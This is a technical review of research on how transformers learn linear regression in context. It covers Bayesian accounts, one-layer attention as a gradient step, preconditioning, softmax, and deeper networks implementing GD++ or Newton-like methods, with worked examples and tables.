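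If the training distribution determines which algorithm a network matches, a network trained on a different distribution of tasks should match the new posterior mean instead of ridge regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) tested this with Garg's architecture in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. In their clearest experiment, tasks had ten dimensions and no noise. The first weight was either 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine were standard Gaussian.

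The posterior mean here averages two predictions, one that assumes the first weight is 3 and one that assumes it is −3, each weighted by its probability given the context. Suppose the first example has a first coordinate of 1, its other coordinates have squares that sum to 9, and its output is 3. The odds in favour of a first weight of 3 are then e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the posterior mean of that weight is about 2.3. Minimum-norm least squares would set it to 0.3. The two methods are therefore easy to tell apart on short prompts. The network's errors were almost the same as those of the posterior mean, and its implied weights were nearly identical to the posterior mean's at every context length.

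Panwar and colleagues argue that the network therefore doesn't need to identify the type of task before solving it, since the formula does both at once. But the match in predictions cannot settle this, because a network that computed both candidate predictions, estimated the two probabilities and combined the results would give the same answers.

They also tested whether transformers have an inherent preference for simple functions. The tasks were sums of sines and cosines with frequencies from 1 to 10. When every training function could contain all ten frequencies, the network's predictions from two examples showed no preference for any frequency. In another training set, the highest frequency varied from function to function, so frequency 1 was always available and frequency 10 rarely was. The network trained on this set favoured low frequencies when the prompt was short. Training data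 weighted towards high frequencies reversed the preference, so the bias came from the data, as the Bayesian account predicts.

Wakayama and Suzuki mixed linear and nonlinear tasks for which the posterior mean has an exact formula. The error of a well-trained GPT-2-style network closely tracked that of the posterior mean on 1,000 new prompts per context length. After a few examples, it was also close to the error of a predictor given the task type. The gap generally shrank with more or longer training prompts.

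The evidence is weaker where the posterior mean requires too much computation. For some task families, Panwar and colleagues approximated it by random sampling, and where the sampling did not converge, they used strong existing methods instead. Such a method can be far from Bayes-optimal. For example, on sparse tasks with three nonzero weights out of 20, Garg and colleagues compared the network with Lasso, a version of least squares that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so favours sparse solutions.

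| Method | Error after 5 examples | Error after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares (expected) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Trained transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from a counting argument. There are 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20. With four or more noiseless examples, only the correct choice fits them all exactly, with probability 1. The Bayes-optimal predictor could therefore try every choice and recover w without error. After five examples, the transformer had removed less than half of the error, whereas this search would remove all of it. The transformer performed like a good practical algorithm, far short of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

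The theory allows for this because it describes the best possible learner without guaranteeing that training will find it. Ridge regression needs one matrix inverse, whereas exact inference on the sparse tasks appears to need a search. Panwar and colleagues hypothesize that a network with limited capacity may settle on the best approximation to Bayesian inference it can compute, which could explain why small networks resemble gradient descent.

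Linear regression is unusual in that the optimal predictor is also a standard method, and some tasks have no textbook algorithm for a transformer to match. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on random decision trees, which determine the output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the signs of the coordinates. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs.

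### The error that remains

Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar data. They trained the same architecture as Garg and colleagues on noiseless 20-dimensional prompts, with inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace, and tested it on new prompts of the same kind. When a prompt had too few examples to determine the answer, the transformer and least squares had similar errors. Once there were enough, the error of least squares fell several orders of magnitude below the transformer's.

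The measurement agrees with earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who reported errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 at context lengths where least squares has zero error. The dispute is about how to interpret such a gap.

The ratio between the errors exaggerates the gap because least squares has no error in this setting apart from rounding, so any approximate method looks orders of magnitude worse. If the outputs had noise of variance 1, least squares would have a normalised error of about 0.05 at 40 examples in 20 dimensions. This is almost 90 times the 0.0006 in Garg and colleagues' work, so an approximation error that small would hardly be visible. In the comparison by Hill and colleagues, the error of ridge regression was also orders of magnitude above that of least squares, even though ridge regression is an established regression algorithm.

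No single ridge regression penalty explains both errors that Garg and colleagues report, so the network's remaining error has some other source. For Gaussian inputs, an error of 0.0006 at 40 examples requires a penalty λ of about 0.3, but that penalty would give an error of about 0.07 at 20 examples, more than three times the network's. A λ of about 0.02 would match the network's error at 20 examples but give an error of only a few millionths at 40.

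Part of the explanation may be that this error has very little effect on the training loss. The loss averages over all context lengths from 0 to 40, and even least squares has large errors on short contexts, so its own average is about 0.26. Removing the network's error at 40 examples would lower the network's average loss by about 0.000015, or less than 0.01%. Longer training does not seem to help much. Hill and colleagues extended it from 500,000 to 1.5 million steps without an appreciable change in performance.

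The architecture allows a closer match. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression and least squares to any chosen precision. The network size depends on that precision, so any particular network may still have a limit. The proof does not establish whether training finds these approximations.

The gap shows that these networks do not carry out least squares exactly, since an exact procedure would have no such error on well-behaved noiseless problems. Their predictions on familiar prompts can still be described as close to least squares, provided that the description includes a number, such as a normalised squared gap of 0.0006 at 40 examples.

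The gap is also consistent with approximate algorithms. Gradient descent and Newton's method both leave some error when they stop after a fixed number of steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it runs an iterative method, it must also stop early. Hill and colleagues' case against gradient descent and similar rules must therefore depend on their tests with unfamiliar prompts.

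## Does a single attention layer learn gradient descent?

One layer of linear self-attention is simple enough to analyse exactly, unlike a 12-layer transformer. Researchers can write down every function that such a layer can compute, prove which has the lowest error, and check whether training finds it. If each token holds an input together with its output, and the tasks average to zero, the trained layer performs one step of gradient descent, largely because it can compute little else.

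### One gradient step in one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues begin with weights chosen by hand. Each context token is (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query token is (x, 0), so the layer's matrices have d + 1 rows and columns. In block form, with a semicolon starting a new row, they are

W_K = W_Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ],  W_V = [ 0, 0 ; w₀ᵀ, −1 ],  P = ηI.

The first three matrices produce the keys, the query vectors and the values, and P multiplies the layer's output. The vector w₀ is the starting point of gradient descent, normally zero. (Von Oswald and colleagues average over the N examples instead of summing, so their P contains η/N.)

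With w₀ = 0, the layer computes its prediction as follows:

1. W_K and W_Q erase the last entry of each token, so the score between example i and the query is the inner product xᵢ·x.
2. W_V erases the input and reverses the sign of the label, which gives the value (0, −yᵢ).
3. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and multiplies by η. This gives (0, −η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)).
4. The layer adds this vector to the query token, whose last entry was 0. A final sign change turns that entry into η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

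This is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero. In the two-example prompt used earlier, the query is (1, −1) and η is 0.2:

| Context token | Key | Score | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0, −2), and multiplying by 0.2 gives (0, 0, −0.4). The query token becomes (1, −1, −0.4), so the prediction is 0.4, as in the earlier calculation.

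The minus sign in W_V turns the context labels into the errors that remain after one gradient step, which a second layer could use to take the next step. The layer updates the context tokens in the same way as the query token, so their labels change from 2 and 3 to 1.0 and 1.4. A single layer doesn't need the sign. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) use the value (0, ηyᵢ) and read the prediction directly from the last entry.

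The layer computes a sum of labels weighted by the scores, without ever forming a weight vector. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts a sum of known labels weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. It is also, up to a constant factor, the averaging method that Garg and colleagues used as a crude baseline. For a single step, "gradient descent" is therefore only one of several accurate names. Von Oswald and colleagues prefer it because it extends to several layers, while they consider the kernel-smoothing view limited to one.

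### What training finds

To see whether training produces the same weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer from small random values. Each task had ten dimensions, ten examples and no noise, and each training step used 2,048 new tasks. They compared the trained layer with the hand-built one, using the η that gave the hand-built layer the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

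On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the hand-built one had nearly the same loss, predictions, and gradients at the query. During training, however, the training loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped abruptly, at a time that depended on the random seed. Using two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own matrices, reduced this instability.

The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones. After the rescaling described earlier, the trained key–query product was close to the identity matrix, apart from its last diagonal entry, and a layer with the average of the trained and hand-built weights had the same loss as both. This match is stronger evidence than any comparison of predictions on sampled prompts, because layers with matching matrix products compute the same function on all prompts, including ones that never appeared in training.

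In a further test, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it using only one application. Both the trained layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. When the researchers multiplied every update by 0.75, the loss of both fell steadily along the same curve for 50 steps.

The divergence is expected for a step size tuned for a single step. In this setup the best η is about 0.15, so repeated steps diverge on any context where XᵀX has an eigenvalue above 2/η, or about 13. A minority of contexts exceed that limit, and their errors soon dominate the average. Damping by 0.75 raises the limit to almost 18, which very few contexts reach. The shared curve shows that the small remaining differences do not build up over 50 applications, but it is not independent evidence, given the match in weights.

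### Why the layer has so little choice

The match is less surprising once one writes out everything that a linear layer can compute. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, note, only the last row of the value-and-output product and the first d columns of the key–query product affect the prediction. Call the row (uᵀ, c) and the columns [ A ; bᵀ ], where u and b are vectors, c is a number and A is a matrix. If the query token does not attend to itself, the prediction is

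ŷ = Σᵢ (u·xᵢ + c yᵢ)(xᵢᵀA x + yᵢ b·x).

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term without labels, one with squared labels, and two that are proportional to the labels. Now reverse the sign of w and of any noise, which leaves the task distribution unchanged if it is symmetric around zero. Every label and the correct answer change sign, but the term without labels and the term with squared labels do not. They are therefore uncorrelated with the answer and can only add error, so the best layer sets them to zero. The other two terms combine into

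ŷ = xᵀ B Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with B = cAᵀ + buᵀ.

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero for any matrix B, so training can only choose B. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, then by symmetry B is a multiple of the identity, and the layer only has to learn one number, the step size.

Mahankali and colleagues consider training prompts whose inputs are standard Gaussian but whose labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. Under mild symmetry assumptions, the best attention layer still performs one gradient step on a linear regression problem. This behavior therefore depends heavily on the architecture and does not show that the layer has learned that its tasks are linear.

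### The best matrix

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found the best matrix when the inputs are Gaussian with any covariance, the task weights are standard Gaussian and the labels have no noise. Mahankali and colleagues independently proved that a plain gradient step is optimal for standard Gaussian inputs with noisy labels. Both theorems identify the parameters with the lowest loss but do not prove that training reaches them.

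Zhang, Frei and Bartlett supply a proof of convergence and give the resulting predictor in closed form. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, N the number of examples in each training prompt, and M the number in a test prompt. The trained layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

where tr Λ, the trace, is the sum of the input variances.

Least squares has almost the same formula, but in place of Γ⁻¹ it uses (XᵀX/M)⁻¹, which it computes from the inputs in each prompt. The layer learns Γ⁻¹ in training and uses the same matrix for every prompt. This matrix approaches Λ⁻¹ as N grows. The layer therefore doesn't need to compute an inverse, which sums and products cannot do exactly, but it relies on new inputs having the same covariance as the training inputs.

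With standard Gaussian inputs, Γ⁻¹ is the number N/(N + d + 1). The equivalent step size, which multiplies the sum over examples, is η = 1/(N + d + 1), or 1/(N + d + 1 + σ²) if the labels contain noise of variance σ². For two noiseless examples in two dimensions, the best step size is 1/5, the 0.2 used in the worked example. The layer predicts 0.4 there although the true answer is 1.0, so even the best step size can leave a large error on a particular prompt.

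It does so on average as well. The best single step has a normalised error of (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) on noiseless data:

| Method, 20 dimensions | Error, 20 examples | Error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best single gradient step | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Garg's 12-layer transformer | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

The one-layer theorems therefore cannot explain the accuracy of the large transformers, which must be doing something much better than a single gradient step. Mahankali and colleagues show that training makes a single layer approximate ridge regression, but the layer cannot match it exactly, because ridge regression's weights involve a matrix inverse and the layer's implied weights are at most quadratic in the inputs.

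### What preconditioning adds

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step does badly. Suppose Λ = diag(1, 0.01), as in an earlier example. The average of yᵢxᵢ is close to Λw = (w₁, 0.01w₂), so a step with η = 1/N recovers the first weight but only about 1% of the second. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ would correct this by scaling the second entry up by a factor of 100.

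The best layer uses a smaller correction. For prompts of 20 examples, Γ⁻¹ multiplies the two entries by about 0.91 and 16, so on average the layer recovers 91% of the first weight and only 16% of the second. It multiplies the second entry by less than 100 because that entry also contains w₁ times the average of xᵢ₁xᵢ₂, where xᵢ₁ and xᵢ₂ are the two coordinates of an input. The average of xᵢ₁xᵢ₂ is zero in the long run, but over 20 examples it has a standard deviation of 0.022. Multiplying by 100 would turn this into an error of about 2.2 in the second weight, which is typically about 1. With 1,000 examples these chance correlations are much smaller, and the best layer recovers about 91% of the second weight too.

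Ahn and colleagues compare the trace term in Γ, which causes this shrinkage, to a regulariser whose strength depends on the number of examples. The term resembles the penalty in ridge regression, but it appears even when the data have no noise. Ridge regression would need no penalty on such data because it inverts the actual prompt's XᵀX, including any chance correlations. The layer still needs shrinkage to account for the difference between that matrix and its average. The length of the training prompts fixes the amount of shrinkage, so it stays the same on longer test prompts that no longer need it.

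### How much the convergence proof covers

The training loss is not convex, so gradient-based training could get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that it doesn't get stuck under certain conditions. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss over all tasks. They merge the key and query matrices into one trainable matrix, and the value and output matrices into another. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025) studies attention both with merged key and query matrices and with separate ones.

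The interpretation of the theorem depends most on the initialisation, which in the notation above sets u = 0 and b = 0, c to a small positive number, and A to a small random matrix of a particular type. The layer therefore already performs a preconditioned gradient step before training starts, but with the wrong matrix. By the same sign-reversal argument as before, u and b receive no gradient and remain zero. The theorem shows that training tunes the matrix correctly. The evidence that training discovers the gradient step from unstructured random weights is experimental and comes from von Oswald and colleagues.

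### Softmax and separate tokens

Standard transformers use softmax, which breaks the match with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax head to reach the loss of one gradient step, whichever learning rate and initial weights they tried. When a score sᵢ is small, its exponential is about 1 + sᵢ, so each example's weight is roughly (1 + sᵢ)/N rather than proportional to sᵢ. The extra 1 adds an unwanted average of the labels to the output.

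A second head can subtract that average. Two-head softmax layers came much closer to gradient descent, though they still had trouble matching its loss. Their weights showed the expected cancellation, since the off-diagonal entries of the two key–query products were nearly equal and opposite. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (2024) likewise concludes that multi-head attention outperforms the best single-head solution on noiseless regression.

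The same approximation suggests one reason for the remaining gap. Because softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, the weights are closer to (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/N, where s̄ is the average score. Subtracting one head from another with opposite scores removes the 1 but leaves s̄. The layer therefore takes a gradient step on the labels minus their mean. In the two-example prompt, the labels 2 and 3 would become −0.5 and 0.5, and the prediction at (1, −1) would have the wrong sign. The effect is much weaker with ten examples.

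The construction also needs each input and its label in the same token, because a linear layer can't otherwise multiply xᵢ by yᵢ. Garg's prompts, like ordinary text, don't pair them this way. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. Despite having two layers, it reached only the loss of one gradient step, and training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. They interpret this as copying: the first layer merges each input with its label, and the second performs the gradient step. They could train the network only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to help with copying but hinder the regression step.

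*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises a broader objection to this line of work. As Xie, Yuan and colleagues summarise it in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (2025), many of the theoretical results depend on linear attention, hand-built weights, or the assumption that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is false for real models. Hand-built weights are less of a concern for the one-layer case, where training finds the same weights, but the other two objections still apply.

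### When the tasks share a mean

All the results so far assume that task weights average to zero. Suppose instead that they vary around some other vector w*, so that the tasks have something in common. A good learner should then start from w* and use the context to correct it:

ŷ = w*·x + xᵀ B Σᵢ (yᵢ − w*·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The linear layer can compute the correction. In von Oswald's construction, setting w₀ = w* in W_V makes the layer subtract w*·xᵢ from each label. But it cannot compute the first part, w*·x, which depends on the query alone, because every term in the layer's output is a sum over context examples and the query token's answer slot contains 0.

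The layer's closest substitute for w*·x is a sum such as (1/M) Σ (w*·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x), which equals w*·x on average but varies with the inputs in the prompt. In one dimension, with w* = 10 and x = 1, the starting guess should be 10, but the layer can only produce 10 times the average of xᵢ². With ten standard Gaussian inputs, this average has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the guess is typically off by about 4.5.

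Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best linear attention layer has an expected squared error that exceeds that of the best corrected model by at least

2‖w*‖² / (3(M + 1)).

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions and a mean of 10 in every coordinate, the excess is at least 32.5. The corrected model's squared error is only 6.9 if the weights have variance 1 around their mean and the labels have no noise. The excess grows with the squared length of the mean but shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ becomes more predictable.

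They fix this by adding a linear version of the feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), after the attention layer. The query token still contains x at that point, so the MLP can compute w*·x and add it to the answer. The combined block can perform one preconditioned gradient step from any learned starting point. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that the best block takes such a step from w*, and that its error does not depend on w*. Their convergence proof covers only training the starting point and the matrix directly, and they leave the training of the full block to future work.

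They also trained GPT-2-style transformers with six layers, with and without MLPs, on noiseless tasks in 20 dimensions with 40 examples:

| Mean of each task weight | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The zero-mean row is a useful control because it shows that removing the MLPs does little harm by itself. The theorem doesn't cover softmax or multiple layers, so the experiment extends the theorem's conclusion rather than testing it. A mean of 10 is also extreme, since it is ten standard deviations from zero in every coordinate.

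Xie and colleagues asked whether more attention heads could replace the MLP. They trained single linear layers with ten examples in ten dimensions and a non-zero mean. The loss fell markedly as they added heads, up to d + 1 = 11, and then stopped falling. They prove that further heads cannot help, because a layer with d + 1 heads can already compute any function that is linear in the query and in the sums of products of context entries. Even with 11 heads, the layer's loss stayed above that of one gradient step from w*, by an amount roughly proportional to ‖w*‖².

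Xie and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the 0 in the last entry of the query token with an initial guess v·x, where v is a trainable vector. If training sets v to w*, this guess supplies the missing part of the prediction, and a single head can add the correction. In experiments, this layer matched one gradient step from w* in loss, predictions and gradients. They conjecture but have not proved that this solution is the best possible for their layer.

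They contrast this with the MLP remedy, which they say leads to a Newton step instead of a gradient step. The two steps are the same for the standard Gaussian inputs in their experiments, because the best matrix in Zhang, Wu and Bartlett's formula is then a multiple of the identity.

One of their theorems is too strong. They state that when w has a non-zero mean and contexts are infinitely long, the gradient of the loss is non-zero for every setting of the multi-head layer's weights. But with infinitely many standard Gaussian examples, the average of yᵢxᵢ equals w, whatever the mean of w. An ordinary gradient step from zero then makes no error, so the squared loss is zero and its gradient must be zero too. The gap they measured with ten examples does not depend on this theorem, and it is consistent with the lower bound of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, which goes to zero as the context grows.

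The failure also depends on the token format. If every token included an extra constant 1, one head could produce w*·x exactly by giving every example the value 1 and the score w*·x, and another head could compute the correction.

Xie and colleagues also tested initial guesses in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models rated the similarity of two sentences after seeing ten labelled examples, and their squared error fell when the prompt included guesses from a small separate model. These guesses contain information about the answer, so they could help a model however it learns from its prompt.

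## What do deeper transformers compute?

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best single gradient step leaves about a third of the error, while Garg's 12-layer transformer leaves almost none. The extra layers must therefore do something that one attention layer cannot. Researchers have proposed that they run repeated gradient descent, an accelerated variant called GD++, or a method similar to Newton's. Transformers have the capacity to implement any of these, so the dispute is about which one, if any, they learn in training.

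### What a deep transformer could run

Akyürek and colleagues proved that ordinary transformer layers can run two textbook methods. Their proof uses four operations that a single layer can closely approximate: copying numbers from an earlier token to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored in the same token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a linear map plus a constant. A chain of layers can combine these operations into a longer calculation.

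The first construction by Akyürek and colleagues takes a gradient step on a single example. It computes w·x, subtracts the label, multiplies the difference by x and uses the result to correct w. The token vectors only need a length proportional to d, but the written-out construction uses nine operations per example, so a pass through 40 examples would take more than 300 layers. The best network they trained had 16 layers.

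The second construction computes ridge regression without inverting a matrix from scratch. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when one example arrives:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

Each update to the inverse divides only by a single number. In the two-example prompt used earlier, ridge regression with λ = 1 starts from A = I, whose inverse is also I. Adding the input (1, 0) changes the inverse to diag(0.5, 1), and adding (1, 1) changes it to the matrix with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying that matrix by Xᵀy = (5, 3) gives (1.4, 0.8), the ridge weights found before. Each token has to store a d × d matrix, so this construction needs token vectors of length proportional to d².

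*Transformers as Statisticians* instead constructs a transformer with L + 1 layers that approximates L steps of gradient descent on any loss in a broad class of smooth convex functions, including the ridge regression loss. The approximation error grows only linearly with L.

The number of steps gradient descent needs depends on the condition number of XᵀX, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how much the context's inputs vary along one direction. The ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, which lowers the ratio. In the two-example prompt, λ = 1 lowers it from 6.9 to 2.6. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size then needs 9 steps instead of 24 to guarantee that the error in the weights shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

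These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Akyürek and colleagues describe their layer and size counts as enough to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Their trained networks made ridge-like predictions with shorter token vectors than the ridge construction uses. Length 16 was enough in 8 dimensions and length 32 in 16 dimensions, where d² is 64 and 256. The construction in *Transformers as Statisticians* replaces softmax with a different function, so it doesn't directly describe a standard network.

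### Gradient descent on transformed inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues studied what stacks of linear self-attention layers learn to compute. Their one-layer construction extends directly to K layers that perform K gradient steps, but trained K-layer networks generally outperformed K steps of plain gradient descent. A variant they call GD++ described the trained networks much better.

GD++ takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input, including the query, by

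I − γS, with S = XᵀX,

where γ is a small number. A single attention head can do both at once. In the one-layer construction, the value matrix erased the inputs. In GD++ it keeps them, and the output matrix multiplies them by −γ before the layer adds them to the tokens.

This transformation speeds up the next gradient step because it changes each eigenvalue of S from λ to λ(1 − γλ)². Small eigenvalues hardly change and large ones shrink, so the condition number falls and a much larger step size becomes safe.

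In the two-example prompt, the eigenvalues of S are 2.62 and 0.38. With γ = 0.2 they become 0.59 and 0.33, and the condition number drops from 6.9 to 1.8. The next table compares three ways of taking a second step after a first step with η = 0.2:

| Second step | Prediction at (1, −1) | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, η = 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.36 |
| Plain, η = 0.37 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| GD++ with γ = 0.2, η = 1.7 | 0.89 | 3.04 |
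| Correct answer | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Plain gradient descent improves with a better second step size, so a fair comparison should allow one. GD++ still comes closer to the true weights overall. Repeated steps of size 1.7 on the original inputs would diverge, because the step size limit there is about 0.76.

When γ equals the step size of the same layer, a GD++ layer can also be seen as replacing each example with a combination of all the examples, using the same coefficients for inputs and labels. In the prompt above, the examples become the input (0.6, −0.2) with label 1.0 and the input (0.4, 0.6) with label 1.4. The weights (2, 1) still fit both exactly, so the new regression problem has the same solution, but it is easier to solve. Lutz and colleagues found this kind of recombination in the transformer they trained.

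γ has to suit the data, because an eigenvalue close to 1/γ is reduced almost to zero. For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues report eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks. The network they trained on such prompts had a γ of 0.099, so 1/γ was safely above the largest eigenvalue. By their formula, this γ lowers the condition number for that whole range from about 80 to 16. Slightly larger values of γ made the condition numbers increase sharply on some tasks.

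The evidence for GD++ is strongest for looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. A network that looped one layer twice had a lower loss than two steps of plain gradient descent and matched GD++ in its loss and its implied weights. Averaging its parameters with those of a hand-built GD++ layer did not raise the loss, which shows that the parameters themselves match, as they did for the single layer. This match also held for a network that looped one layer ten times.

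For five layers with separate parameters, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and γ for each layer. With these ten numbers, GD++ matched the trained network almost perfectly, and both had a loss close to zero. The matrix products in the five layers contain 1,210 entries, so GD++ is a much simpler description of the network. But this network failed the averaging test, as mentioned earlier, so the evidence that it implements GD++ comes only from its behaviour. The match was also worse far from the training data.

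A 12-layer network with four attention heads and MLPs showed a similar resemblance, but it still used linear attention. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, made a two-layer network less accurate than two gradient steps and weakened the match. GD++ is therefore a good account of deep linear attention, but it is more speculative as an account of standard transformers.

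### The case for a Newton-like method

Fu and colleagues studied standard 12-layer transformers with softmax and a causal mask, and concluded that they approximate a second-order method. Their main example of such a method is Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix.

In one dimension, this iteration finds 1/s without division. It starts from a guess m and repeats m ← 2m − sm². For s = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, which approach the correct value of 0.25. Each iteration squares the relative error, so it falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%. The matrix version works the same way, with S in place of s.

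If κ is the condition number and ε the desired error, the number of steps grows as follows:

- **Gradient descent:** in proportion to κ log(1/ε).
- **Newton's iteration:** in proportion to log κ + log log(1/ε).

A 12-layer network has too few layers for a slow method, so its rate of improvement from layer to layer helps identify the method it uses. Fu and colleagues found that between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three iterations multiply it by eight. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

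The newly trained readouts, rather than the layers, are unlikely to be the source of this pattern. As a control, Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same task and gave it readouts in the same way. Its first layer was already as accurate as its last, so readouts do not automatically show an improvement with depth.

They then repeated the transformer experiment on harder inputs. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, and their directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on standard Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well.

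This result rules out a network that performs one ordinary gradient step per layer with a fixed step size. However, fixed-step gradient descent is a weak baseline on such inputs, and a better one would at least vary its step size. With unlimited examples, S/N would have only the eigenvalues 100 and 1, so two gradient steps with step sizes of 1/100 and 1 would solve the problem exactly. With forty examples, the eigenvalues spread around those two values, which makes the problem harder.

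Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method. Their construction uses k + 8 layers for k iterations, with three layers to set up the first guess, one for each iteration, and five to read out the prediction. The token vectors only need a length proportional to d. This agrees with an experiment with d = 20, where lengths of 32 and 64 were enough to match least squares and smaller ones were not.

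However, a 12-layer network built this way could run only four iterations, while the trained one performed as if it had run 21, so the trained network cannot be following this construction. The proof also uses attention without softmax or a causal mask. The convergence rates are therefore evidence that the trained network uses a fast method, but we can't tell from them which steps it takes.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) extends the comparison to logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no outputs. It plots the loss of trained transformers with 1 to 40 layers alongside the loss after corresponding steps of Newton's method.

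### Can GD++ be fast enough?

The rates that Fu and colleagues measured don't decide between Newton's method and GD++, because GD++ is noticeably faster than gradient descent. Their argument relies partly on a known lower bound, which says that gradient-based methods cannot converge much faster than gradient descent on well-conditioned problems. That bound applies to methods that get information about S through one gradient at a time, whereas GD++ also uses S to change the inputs from which the next layer computes its gradient.

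For all three methods, the error that remains in each direction is a polynomial in the eigenvalue λ, but the degree grows at different rates. Gradient descent adds one to the degree at every step, so it reaches degree 5 after five steps. Newton's method, started from a multiple of the identity matrix, reaches degree 32 after five iterations. GD++ roughly triples the degree in each layer and reaches 121 after five layers.

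A higher degree does not guarantee a smaller error, but suitable values of γ do make GD++ fast. Let L be the largest eigenvalue of S. Suppose the first layer uses γ = η = 4/(3L), and each later layer uses values nine times larger than the layer before. With these values, λ(1 − γλ)² is never more than a ninth of the layer's largest possible eigenvalue, so this maximum falls ninefold in every layer. The fraction of the error that remains in a direction is the square root of its new eigenvalue divided by its original one. After k layers, that fraction is therefore at most

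√κ / 3ᵏ.

For a condition number of 100, 12 such layers leave at most 0.002% of the error in any direction. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size could leave 79% after 12 steps, and would need more than 500 steps to guarantee 0.002%.

This schedule reduces the error bound by a constant factor per layer, whereas Newton's method eventually accelerates. But the schedule is simple and uses the same γ for every prompt, so GD++ can do better. The gradient descent variant in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* even converges as fast as Newton's method. An exponential gap between transformers and plain gradient descent is therefore evidence that transformers don't implement plain gradient descent, but much weaker evidence that they don't implement a method that transforms the data between steps.

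### Does the algorithm change with depth?

Akyürek and colleagues took a different approach and trained separate networks of different depths. They used noiseless eight-dimensional problems and chose the best width and number of heads for each depth. They then asked which reference algorithm had the smallest squared prediction difference from the network on underdetermined contexts:

| Layers in the network | Closest reference algorithm |
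|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, with a poor absolute fit |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

They call these regimes algorithmic phases, and they found similar phases in 16 dimensions when they varied the length of the token vectors instead of the depth.

The ridge phase occurred even though the data contained no noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor was therefore least squares, and a penalty could only increase the expected error. Limited capacity must have kept the smaller networks from reaching the optimum.

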